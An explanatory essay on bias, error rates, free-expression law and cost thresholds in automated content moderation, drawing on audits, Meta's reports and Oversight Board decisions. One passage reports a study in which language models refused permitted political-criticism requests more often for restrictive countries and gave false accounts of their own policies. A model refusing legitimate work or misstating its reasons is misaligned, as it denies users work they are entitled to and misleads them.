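The team also used SHAP, a technique that hides words to estimate how much each contributes to a score. Words like "gay" and "jews" contributed to wrongful flags, and cheerful words like "lucky" and "health" contributed to missed violations. This would explain both kinds of error. A service that relies on identity words will flag a post like "A man yelled 'go back where you came from' at my mum" more readily if the post says which group she belongs to, and it will miss contempt that doesn't name a group.

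Two of the researchers then read samples of the errors. Neutral sentences containing an identity word made up 27% of Microsoft's wrongful flags in the sample but 6% of Perspective's. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7%, depending on the service. These are shares of errors and don't measure how often a service wrongly flags dialect. The researchers also thought that 13% of Perspective's supposed wrongful flags were hateful, so some of the measured errors reflect disagreement with the original annotators.

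The results are more than two years old, and the companies can change their services at any time, so audits like this need repeating. A method that needs fewer queries may help. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) chose each batch of queries according to where two stand-in models disagreed most. They estimated the gap in AUC between groups to within 0.02 using 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling. However, they had deliberately built a large bias into the model they audited, and a subtle bias in a commercial service might take longer to measure.

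### Languages

Most of this evidence is in English. According to *Lost in Moderation*, studies often find that moderation models perform worse in other languages, including Hindi and Arabic. On the random tweets in *HateDay*, public detectors also did especially badly in the non-European languages.

A platform can make errors more unequal by applying one threshold to every language. Perspective gave German posts inflated scores, so a threshold that suited English would have removed more harmless posts in German. Setting a separate threshold for each language would fix a uniform shift in scores, but not a model that ranks posts badly because it was trained on too little text in that language. Choosing each threshold also requires labelled posts, which smaller languages may not have.

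Perspective's average precision on *HateDay* was much higher in French than in English, but this may be because the French tweets contained more hate, or hate that was easier to detect, rather than because Perspective works better in French.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are hard to moderate because the same word can express affection or contempt. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs that they call the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. They were told to assume that the author belonged to the group and to decide whether the slur expressed some form of reclamation. The majority label was reclaimed for about 59% of the posts and derogatory for the rest.

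The audit covered eight models, with Perspective API as a baseline. Four were general-purpose (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model trained on WildChat conversations) and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). When a system could not answer the question directly, the researchers converted its output, counting an "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard as "derogatory".

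The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority. Kappa ranged from −0.10 (worse than chance) to 0.30 across the three slurs and was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system and never exceeded 0.04. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been correct 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, both with added definitions.

WildGuard flagged every post that used a reclaimed slur, but its developers built it mainly to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Llama Guard's failure is harder to excuse because its written policy prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which an affectionate use of a slur doesn't do. It still flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate.

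Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions of the six systems that could take them. F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems and fell for Llama 3.1 and the WildChat model. The models' explanations changed more consistently than their decisions. The explanations repeated the vocabulary of the definitions whatever the verdict, and no longer mentioned details of the post such as emoji.

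ShieldGemma returns a probability instead of an explanation. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language isn't a violation, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost the same size. Much of the improvement therefore came from greater leniency, which easily raises the score on a test where most posts are acceptable.

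The basic test was partly unfair to the models because its instructions omitted that the author belonged to the group, which the annotators had been told to assume. The expanded instructions included this information, so some of the improvement may have come from that addition.

The audit suggests that the models are close to chance on language reclaimed within Black communities. It doesn't establish that they are worse than chance on the n-word, because with 100 posts per slur, a kappa near zero could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. The models are old by the standards of late 2026 and newer ones may do better, but even a more capable model can't recover a fact about the speaker that the post doesn't contain. Chance and Chang propose sending such posts to human reviewers, which is sensible as long as the reviewers can see the account and the conversation.

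### A second look at doubtful cases

Another approach is to check a model's consistency while it works. For FairToT, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, replace the group named in a sentence with several others and ask a language model to score each version. They calculate a risk from two numbers:

R = 0.5 × min(V, 0.25)/0.25 + 0.5 × E

V is the variance of the scores across the versions of this sentence. E measures how erratically the model treats each group across many sentences, averaged over the groups. If R is at least 0.35, a second prompt instructs the model to judge the meaning of the sentence and ignore the group.

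In the paper's example, the scores for three groups are 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 at first and 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73 after the second prompt. By the formula, this sentence shouldn't have triggered the second prompt, because its variance adds only about 0.01 to R. Even with E at 0.24, the highest average in the main results, R would be about 0.13. The rule responds only to very large differences, even though a gap of 0.19 between two groups is enough for one post to be removed and the other left up.

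The second prompt also nearly guarantees the reported improvement. It instructs the model to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other and to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in turn so that they aren't identical. Those three offsets have a variance of 0.000067, and most of the variances that Ren and colleagues report after the second prompt are about 0.00007. Because they measured how well the model followed the instruction and not how accurate its scores were, a model that gave every sentence a score near 0.72 would have done just as well.

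If swapping only the group named in a post changes its score a lot, the post is still a good candidate for human review, whatever the right score is. A reviewer can also notice when the swap changes the post's meaning, as it can in a sentence about a particular group's history.

### Political viewpoint

Accusations of political bias are usually based on unequal punishment. *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended by the following summer as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when groups of ordinary Republicans rated the sites. A neutral rule against such links would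 therefore have produced unequal suspensions.

The study undermines the argument that unequal sanctions show biased enforcement. It doesn't show that Twitter's enforcement was fair, because it didn't measure wrongful suspensions on either side. It also concerns misinformation, and people of different politics agreed fairly well about which sites to distrust but agree less about what is respectful. Conservative and liberal annotators differ over which posts are offensive, and Meta and Mastodon have opposite rules about calling transgender people mentally ill. A model can apply either rule perfectly and still favour one side's view of what respect requires.

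The formula for wrongful flags shows why both sides of this dispute can have a point. Suppose groups A and B are supporters of two political parties. At equal precision and recall, group B receives twice as many flags because it commits twice as many violations, but its members who follow the rules also face twice the risk of a wrongful flag on each acceptable post. They have a legitimate grievance even if nobody at the company had a political motive, and the fact that their side breaks the rules more often doesn't answer it.

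Moderation decisions can also depend on which vendor's system a site uses. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems, including Perspective API and several language models, on more than 1.3 million invented sentences about 125 groups. The systems often disagreed about identical sentences. They were more consistent about groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation than about groups defined by education, class or personal interests. Many hate speech rules don't protect the second kind of group, so the disagreement may partly reflect different definitions. Either way, two sites with the same stated policy could treat the same insult to people without degrees differently.

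### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can classify the same post differently even if they come from the same company and use the same data and definition. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained toxicity classifiers that differed only in incidental choices such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting values. The classifiers were about equally accurate overall but gave conflicting results on some posts.

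Two models that are each right about 95% of posts can disagree about as many as 10% of them, if they never make the same mistake. Choosing one over the other changes whose posts are removed but not the overall accuracy, nor the gaps between groups if each model's mistakes are spread evenly across groups. A platform could therefore pass every test in this section and still remove someone's post only because of the random seed an engineer happened to use in training.

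A company can find many of these posts by training several copies of its model, comparing their verdicts, and having people review the posts on which the copies disagree. This takes more computing and staff time, and it won't reveal mistakes that all the copies share. A company that trains only one copy can't tell which verdicts are arbitrary.

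## What moderation costs free expression

A wrongful removal silences someone who followed the rules. A removal that follows the rules can also be unjust, if the rule forbids something people should be free to say. Error rates don't capture this injustice because they only measure whether decisions match the platform's policy. The Oversight Board and many lawyers use a test from human-rights law to judge the policy as well.

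### The human-rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most of the world's states, protects freedom of expression. A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction meets three conditions. The first is legality, which requires a rule clear enough that people know what it forbids and officials can't enforce it however they like. The second is a legitimate aim, which must be to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. The third is that the restriction must be necessary and proportionate, which means that no milder measure would work and the harm to expression isn't out of proportion to the benefit.

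A rule that said only "be respectful" would probably fail the legality test, because the person who wrote the parking comment couldn't know in advance whether "idiot" breaks it. Detailed rules do better, but only if people know them. Meta lets users clear a first minor violation by completing a short course. Nearly half of the users who answered a question about it said they hadn't known the rule they broke, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

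A rule about equal standing protects the rights of others, which is a legitimate aim. A rule requiring good manners is harder to justify, because sparing people offence is not a recognised legitimate aim.

In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (April 2025), the Oversight Board applied the necessity condition to two Facebook posts that showed South Africa's apartheid-era flag. It found that the posts broke Meta's rule on hateful ideologies, but a majority voted to leave them up because removal wasn't the least intrusive way to address the harm. A classifier that flagged those posts would have applied Meta's rule correctly, and the Board would still have reversed the removal. In the same set of decisions, a majority ordered Meta to remove a Polish party's post that used a racist slur about migrants, because the post increased the risk of discrimination and violence before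 an election.

The treaty binds states, not companies. San Martín (2023) explains in *Meta's Oversight Board* that human-rights law originally protected individuals from states, and that the growing power of businesses drew attention to their effects on rights. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights partly fill this gap. Under them, companies should look for harm to human rights before and during a project, reduce it, and offer a remedy to the people affected. A user can't sue a company just for breaking the principles, but Meta has publicly committed to them and its Oversight Board holds it to that commitment. ECNL (2025), a European non-profit that works on civil-society law, argues that human-rights law also gives companies a common standard across countries, which their own values don't.

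People who apply the same standard can still disagree. In the April decisions, Board members applied the same test to the same facts but wrote extensive minority opinions about six of the 11 posts. They were unanimous about three posts that advocated violence during the 2024 riots in the UK. The test seems to work best on the clearest cases, and on the others it at least makes the decision-makers give their reasons.

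### Lawful but offensive speech in the US and the EU

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government, not private platforms. The government can punish true threats and incitement to imminent violence, but not hate speech in general, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Matal v. Tam* (2017). "You're an idiot and nobody asked you" and the polite post about keeping Roma neighbours out of the pool are therefore both lawful, but a platform can still remove them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed as the platform's own expression. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms from most lawsuits over good-faith removals. An American whose acceptable post is removed can complain to the company but has little chance in court.

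European law protects offensive speech too, but less completely. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". The court also lets states punish hate speech. Since 2008, EU law has required member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of race, religion or ethnic origin. Some national laws go further, such as Germany's, which punishes personal insults. Calling a stranger an idiot can in principle be a crime there.

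The Digital Services Act takes its definition of illegal content from these other laws. It lets platforms remove lawful posts under their own terms but doesn't require them to, however offensive the posts are. Platforms must explain their rules clearly and enforce them in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for users' fundamental rights. They must also give reasons to a user whose post they restrict, which matters as a form of respect. All but the smallest platforms must hear complaints for free, and they can't leave the decisions to automation alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. The largest platforms must assess each year whether their systems, including moderation, endanger free expression.

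*ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?* (2024) assessed language models against these European standards and noted that companies' earlier tests hadn't focused on human rights. A high F1 score doesn't show that a system is proportionate, because F1 doesn't account for what was at stake in each post.

### A threshold from the cost of errors

Someone who has to act on an uncertain score can calculate whether removing a post is proportionate. Let p be the probability that the post is a violation, c_wrong the harm of removing an acceptable post, and c_missed the harm of leaving a violation up.

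Expected cost of removing the post = (1 − p) × c_wrong

Expected cost of leaving it up = p × c_missed

Removal is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, so when (1 − p) × c_wrong < p × c_missed. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > c_wrong / (c_wrong + c_missed)

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for removal is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The parking comment stays up because its invented score of 0.72 is below that. Removing it would have an expected loss of 0.28 × 4 = 1.12, compared with 0.72 for leaving it up.

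The formula can also be used to infer how a platform weighs the two errors from the threshold it uses. A platform that removes posts only when the estimated probability of a violation is above 0.95 treats a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a missed violation, whether or not anyone at the company chose that ratio.

The ratio should vary with the kind of post. If missing a death threat is ten times as bad as wrongly removing a post, the threshold for threats is 1/11, or 0.09. If wrongly removing a political comment is ten times as bad as leaving up an insult, the threshold for insults in political threads is 0.91. Using the same threshold for every rule on a site is therefore hard to defend as proportionate.

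A label harms the author less than a removal, because people can still read the post. Suppose a missed violation counts as 1 unit of harm, a wrongful removal as 4 and a wrongful label as 0.5. Some people will read a labelled post and be hurt anyway, so suppose also that a label prevents only 40% of the harm from a violation. The threshold for labelling is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 0.56. If a label prevented all the harm, the threshold would be 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The table shows the expected harm of each choice, using the 40% figure.

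| Probability of a violation | Leave alone | Label | Remove | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 2.40 | Leave alone |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.12 | Label |
| 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.72 | Label |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Remove |

Removal is now better than labelling only above about 0.85. Without labels, the platform would have removed the post in the third row, because 0.82 is above the old threshold of 0.8. The formula gives a numerical version of the least-intrusive-means requirement, under which having a milder option raises the standard for removal. The free-speech group FIRE prefers labels to removal and to ranking posts lower for a similar reason, calling them a "more speech" alternative. But a wrong label can still embarrass the author and lead readers to dismiss what the author says.

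All of this requires calibrated scores. If a model is calibrated on a test set that is half violations, a score of 0.8 corresponds to only about a 10% probability of a violation on a platform where 2.7% of posts are violations. Removing such a post has an expected loss of 3.6, while leaving it up has an expected loss of 0.1, so treating the score as the probability can lead to a very bad decision even when the losses are weighted sensibly. If a model gives inflated scores to posts in one group's dialect, that group in effect faces a lower removal threshold than everyone else.

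Even with perfect scores, the formula doesn't determine what the costs should be, and people who disagree about free speech will disagree about the ratio. It also assigns no cost to removing a true violation, so following it would have meant removing the apartheid flag posts, which did break the rule.

### Counting wrongful removals

Platforms usually count their wrongful removals in one of three ways.

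| Count | What it includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals | Removals that users challenged and the platform reversed | People who didn't notice, gave up or left, and appeals that the platform wrongly rejected |
| Restored posts | Successful appeals, plus mistakes the platform found itself | Mistakes nobody looked at again |
| Audit of randomly chosen removals | Mistakes in challenged and unchallenged removals alike | Mistakes the auditors share, and harm from a bad rule |

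Appeals and restored posts are easy to count but hard to interpret. Meta restores posts that it wrongly removed, but also posts whose "circumstances change", so not every restored post was removed by mistake. Both counts also depend on how much a platform removes. Meta reported fewer appeals and restored posts in early 2025, when it was also removing less. If a platform removes half as many posts and users appeal the same share of removals, appeals fall by half even if its decisions are no better.

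A random audit is the best of the three because every removal has the same chance of selection. It measures the precision of removals, which Meta has published since late 2025. But a good average can hide bad decisions near the threshold. Suppose a platform removes 100 posts, of which 80 were 99% likely to be violations and 20 were 60% likely. Precision is about 91%. If a wrongful removal does four times as much harm as a missed violation, the platform should still have left those 20 posts up. Removing them does 32 units of harm (8 wrongful removals × 4), while leaving them up would do 12. An audit that sampled more heavily from posts just above the threshold would catch this.

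Averages can also hide short spikes in errors. Meta said that its mistake rate held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except during a "very brief" period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful flags.

Fear of removal can stop people from posting, which lawyers call a chilling effect, and an audit of removals can't include posts that were never written. Such an audit also leaves out posts that a platform only labelled or ranked lower, unless the auditors sample those separately.

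### Meta's change of January 2025

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day, not counting its action against large-scale spam, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. If it removed only two million posts a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistaken removals daily.

The following month Mark Zuckerberg announced the higher thresholds and the greater reliance on user reports. Truth on the Market's *Meta's Announcement* (2025) quotes him acknowledging that "this is a trade-off" and describes the decision as a choice about which kind of error to risk. In terms of the formula, Meta had decided to give wrongful removals more weight, relative to missed violations, than its old thresholds implied. Meta also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, and it sometimes added further review before removing content. Extra review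 can prevent wrongful removals without losing many correct ones, so not all of the change was a trade-off.

The table gathers the results that Meta published. Prevalence is the share of views.

| Period | Wrongful removals | Bullying and harassment on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Perhaps 10–20% of removals | Prevalence of 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half | Prevalence of 0.07–0.08% |
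| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% since the effort began | Not among the reported exceptions |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram | Higher, largely because of changes in labelling, according to Meta |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady apart from the bug | Not among the reported exceptions |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram | Not among the reported exceptions |

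The digital-rights group SMEX argued that Meta's US mistakes fell partly because the company is looking for fewer violations. Meta's totals make this plausible, since a company can halve its mistakes simply by removing half as much. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and its actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

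Suppose 15% of the hateful conduct removals were wrong in both years. Wrongful removals would have fallen by more than half, from 1.11 million to 0.51 million, with no improvement in precision. Correct removals would have fallen by 3.4 million. Meta would have given up 5.7 correct removals for each wrongful one it avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is at least 5.7 times as bad as a missed violation.

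The actual trade-off was probably better than that. Raising the threshold for removal first leaves up the posts least likely to be violations, and Meta had also relaxed its hateful conduct rules, so some of the posts it stopped removing no longer broke them. Precision also seems to have improved. If the rough 2024 estimate and the later figures measure the same thing, wrongful removals fell from 10–20% of all removals to 8–9%. SMEX's objection explains some of the fall in mistakes, but probably not all of it.

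To settle the matter, Meta would need to sample the posts that its new settings leave up but its old ones would have removed, and report how many break its rules. The published totals don't show that number.

Evidence about the harm to users is also incomplete. Bullying rose by about one view in 10,000 in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in such posts that March. But Meta said the prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose in the second quarter "as a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes". That is the clearest evidence in Meta's own reports that reducing wrongful removals exposed users to more harmful content. Meta's measure of bullying may miss some of this harm because it leaves out cases that require context. The new reliance on user reports also means that people who receive abuse have to do more of the work of finding it.

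The Oversight Board's main criticism was about procedure. In its April 2025 decisions, it said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and hadn't shared any prior assessment of their effects on human rights. It issued 17 recommendations, including better enforcement of bullying rules that require the target to report the content. It also asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection would affect countries unevenly, especially those with armed conflicts or other crises. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that the Board's first response to the announcement had been relatively mild.

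Some critics also objected to the substance of the announcement. OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg's "Updated" Recipe for Meta* called it a serious threat to human rights. The Board's decisions don't clearly support these critics, since the January policy changes didn't alter the outcome of any of the 11 cases, and in several of them a majority protected offensive speech.

By 2026 Meta had shifted its attention to language models. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to let a new system take the lead only after it has outperformed the existing one in every test, including comparisons with Meta's most experienced reviewers. People can still appeal. But a current employee told the Guardian that moderation now runs with "skeleton teams", some cut by half or two-thirds (quoted in Heer, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, 2026). The same employee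 had tried several times to raise a problem with a moderation team and found the whole team gone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026).

The employees are anonymous and Meta is evaluating its own systems, so neither account is easy to check. Meta's published figures suggest that, compared with 2024, a smaller share of its removals are mistakes. Measured bullying on Facebook rose in the first and third quarters of 2025. Meta attributed the second rise largely to changes in labelling, and didn't mention a fall in its later reports. If the staff who correct mistakes are gone, appeals could also get worse without changing those figures.

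### Arguments about whose speech to protect

Civil-liberties groups tend to worry most about wrongful removals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, supports changes that increase free expression and transparency, whatever the political motive (EFF, 2025). It welcomed Meta's admission that automated systems make many mistakes, mentioned reports that some of them had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content, and hoped that Meta would loosen its restrictions evenly and not just on contentious American topics. In 2020, EFF had argued that platforms' automated moderation must be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. By July 2026, York and McSherry had accepted in the title of their article that automation is "here to stay", and they now argue for transparency and appeals.

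The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), defends laws against hate speech as a protection of dignity, by which he means a person's standing as an equal member of society. People need to be able to go to work or take their children to school confident that others accept them there. Waldron calls this confidence "assurance" and argues that hate speech undermines it by warning members of a group that they aren't safe and showing bigots that others share their views.

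Waldron separates dignity from offence, and he doesn't think the law should protect people's feelings. His argument therefore supports a rule about equal standing but offers little support for one about manners. It would count against the polite pool post, especially if dozens of neighbours endorsed it, but not against "You're an idiot". He was also writing about laws, which carry penalties that a platform can't impose. A platform needs less justification to remove a post than a state needs to prosecute its author, though a removal by Facebook may affect more people than a prosecution would.

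The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a democracy can't fairly enforce anti-discrimination laws against people it forbade to argue against them. Waldron's reply is roughly that the basic equality of racial groups is settled, so society no longer needs robust debate about it. This may work for the clearest cases, but moderation disputes are often about which questions are settled. For example, Meta allows arguments for keeping transgender people out of certain bathrooms, while Mastodon would forbid many of them, and both could use Waldron's reply to defend their rules.

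Another defence of moderation is that it can protect free expression, because abuse also silences people. In *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (2019), the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Jonathon Penney argue that women and members of marginalised groups often withdraw from online discussion after harassment. Their survey research suggested that a law against online harassment would make women more willing to speak and share online. But people's answers about a law may not predict what they would do, and a platform's rule may not have the same effect as a law. Whether removing abuse brings people back into a conversation depends on its effects on later behaviour.

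If the argument is right, lost speech counts toward both costs in the threshold formula. The cost of a missed violation includes whatever its target would have said if she had stayed. Suppose a platform sets the ratio at four to one, considering only the author's speech and the target's distress. If it then decides that the target's lost speech doubles the cost of a missed violation, the ratio becomes two to one and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.67. The parking comment would still be judged against 0.8 and stay up, because its 0.72 is an estimate of rudeness and the comment is unlikely to drive anyone out of town politics. A borderline message in a campaign of harassment might be removed.

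The argument applies to abuse that drives people away, so it is a weaker case for removing everything unpleasant. The evidence on which comments drive people away is mixed. The argument also gives little guidance on which tool to use, because muting or blocking an abuser can protect the target and leave the post up for others.

### Language models and the rule of law

Legal scholars have raised a separate concern about who really makes the rules. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) starts from the distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, but a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because someone has to decide afterwards what was unreasonable. Rules are more predictable but can be too broad or too narrow, while standards adapt to the facts and leave more power to whoever enforces them.

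Facebook's hate speech policy became more rule-like over the years, at least until 2025, with lists of specific attacks and exceptions. Keydar and colleagues argue that language models enforce such policies more like standards, by weighing contextual details in ways that are hard to predict. They call the result "rules by the millions". In effect, the model applies a vast number of tiny rules that no one wrote down or can read.

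Meta's policy permits the word "dyke" where the speaker's intention is clear. If a woman writes "Happy birthday, you old dyke" to a friend, a model might accept the message with a heart emoji and flag it without one, or accept it from an account with a rainbow flag in its profile. Each pattern acts as a rule about what makes an intention clear, but she can't look it up. This is a problem for legality, because she can obey only the rules she knows about.

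The risk is real, but the argument is mainly theoretical, and Keydar and colleagues say only that enforcement "seems" to work this way. Human moderators also have private habits, and they get tired. A model is easier to examine in one respect, because an auditor can change an emoji a thousand times and see how often the verdict changes. Flexible judgement also has advantages for respect. A rule against insulting other users applies to the Roma resident who calls the person who wrote the pool post a racist idiot, while a standard would let a moderator consider what she was answering.

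Aswad and colleagues, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, were also concerned about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms" without human rights necessarily at their core. They asked for regular audits of the models' real performance, with the results fed back into training. Wisniak, writing for ECNL, sees more promise in using the models to explain decisions, sort complex cases and speed up appeals than in using them as "blunt removal tools". These uses fit the cost formula, because a bad explanation usually does less damage than a wrongful removal. But they don't fully answer Keydar and colleagues, since a model that decides which cases people review also has some power over the outcome.

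### The Oversight Board's work on language models

The Oversight Board published its first test of language models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, in July 2026. It examined what the models write, not how they moderate. Researchers asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, mostly to computers in the United States, so the restrictive countries' laws were no obvious reason to refuse.

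Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thai laws against insulting the monarchy. Some models claimed to have a policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then criticised Donald Trump or King Charles when asked. The Board warns that these explanations aren't reliable evidence of why a model refused.

The researchers also asked the models for opinions about governments and leaders. Refusal rates didn't differ significantly between the two groups of countries, but the answers did. Models were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, and more likely to advise against protesting restrictive ones, often because protest there could be dangerous. That advice might be sensible for someone in those countries, so it is weaker evidence of bias than the refusals to write flyers.

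The Board used a small number of prompts and couldn't identify the cause. The pattern could come from training data, later training meant to make models cautious, or deliberate restrictions. The legal scholar Clay Calvert called the problem "real" and contrasted it with the US Federal Trade Commission's more speculative concern about ideological distortion in AI answers (Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*).

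None of this shows that the same models would remove a protester's flyer, because a model can refuse to write something that it would correctly judge to be within a platform's rules. Researchers could test moderation by giving a model one written policy and a set of finished flyers that differ only in the government they criticise, then comparing how often it flags flyers about each government. The July results make this test worth running, because platforms build moderation systems on models from some of the same companies.

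The Oversight Board's work on moderation itself is at an earlier stage. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes a consultation the Board opened on 1 October 2026. The Board asked how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how well the models work in languages with little training data, and how outsiders should audit them. It has not yet published the resulting guidance, which is meant for all companies, not only Meta.

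*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) is a published response from CyberWell, a non-profit that works against online antisemitism. It focuses mostly on missed violations. Its examples include a video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice box emoji stands for Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model with a high threshold for removing posts and no knowledge of the code would leave that video up, while one that had learned to associate the emoji with antisemitism might flag a parent's post about a packed lunch.

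The Board will also draw on confidential early access to Meta's new moderation system, so outsiders may be unable to check some of the Board's findings.

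## Retraining models on chosen examples

Suppose a company's model flags the birthday message to "you old dyke" and misses the polite post about Roma neighbours and the pool. To try to correct both errors, the company can collect affectionate uses of the word and hostile posts without insults, label each with the right verdict, and train the model further on them. The new version will almost certainly do better on similar posts, but that doesn't establish that it moderates better overall.

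### What would show that retraining works

The basic test of retraining compares the model before and after, on posts that neither version has trained on. Some studies compare a retrained model only with other companies' products, which also differ in size, training data and definitions. Retraining another copy on unrelated examples also helps, because extra training can change a model's behaviour whatever the examples contain.

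A retrained model should also be compared with the original model given better instructions. If adding a sentence about reclaimed slurs to the prompt fixes the birthday message, the company didn't need to retrain the model.

At least some test posts should come from a different source than the training posts. Posts set aside from the training collection share its search terms, annotators and mistakes, so a model can do well on them by learning those quirks. Evaluators should also report results by group, since a fix for one group can cause new errors for another.

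The company should then count the acceptable posts that only the new version flags. The earlier system judged a million posts with a recall of 0.67 and wrongly flagged 1.5% of acceptable posts. If retraining raises recall to 0.77 and the wrongful-flag rate to 2%, the system catches 2,700 more violations and wrongly flags about 4,900 more posts. Lowering the old version's threshold might have done the same without any retraining, so the two versions should be compared at equal recall. Even two equally accurate versions can wrongly flag different posts, which totals may not show.

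### PALMS: 80 answers and a more agreeable GPT-3

OpenAI ran an early and influential test of retraining a language model on a small set of examples. It tested the model's own answers to questions, not its moderation of what other people write. The work began with a customer who wanted respectful behaviour from a model, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021). Solaiman and Dennison describe the method in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*.

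The researchers chose eight sensitive topics and described how the model should treat each one. On human characteristics, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They based these positions largely on US and international human rights law. They then wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects such as history and science and 10 on subjects where the model had done badly. A professional writer wrote the answers, which were 40 to 340 words long. In response to "What makes a person beautiful?", the writer explained that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

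Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned several GPT-3 models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on these answers. They checked the results on practice questions and improved the examples once. They also fine-tuned control models on 100 excerpts from books and Wikipedia to see whether good prose alone made a difference.

The final test had 40 questions, five per topic. Each model answered each question three times. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The table gives the average ratings for the largest model.

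| Topic | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion and destabilization | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

Human ratings rose by about one point on average, and larger models improved more than smaller ones. Perspective API's toxicity scores also fell, with the control models scoring between the original and retrained versions. Those scores are flawed, so the human ratings are better evidence. Retraining did little damage to other skills, such as arithmetic and trivia. On 12 of 18 tests of these skills, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its earlier result, and the biggest loss was about two points,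 in six-digit addition.

Only six of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the training set, so the model wasn't just repeating its training examples. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that it drew on similar text from its original training. They add that this method could in theory instill nearly any position, which is a concern if the person choosing the examples can't be trusted.

The ratings measure agreement with OpenAI's positions, and a poor answer could still get a better rating. One test question came from a child whose teacher was abusing them. The original model defended the teacher. The retrained model recognised the abuse and suggested whom to tell, but it also said the child should be "very grateful" to have a choice. That answer's rating was close to the retrained model's average for the topic.

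Some biases also changed form instead of disappearing. After retraining, the word most associated with Muslims in the largest model changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", while in two smaller retrained models it was "Isil" and "Terrorism".

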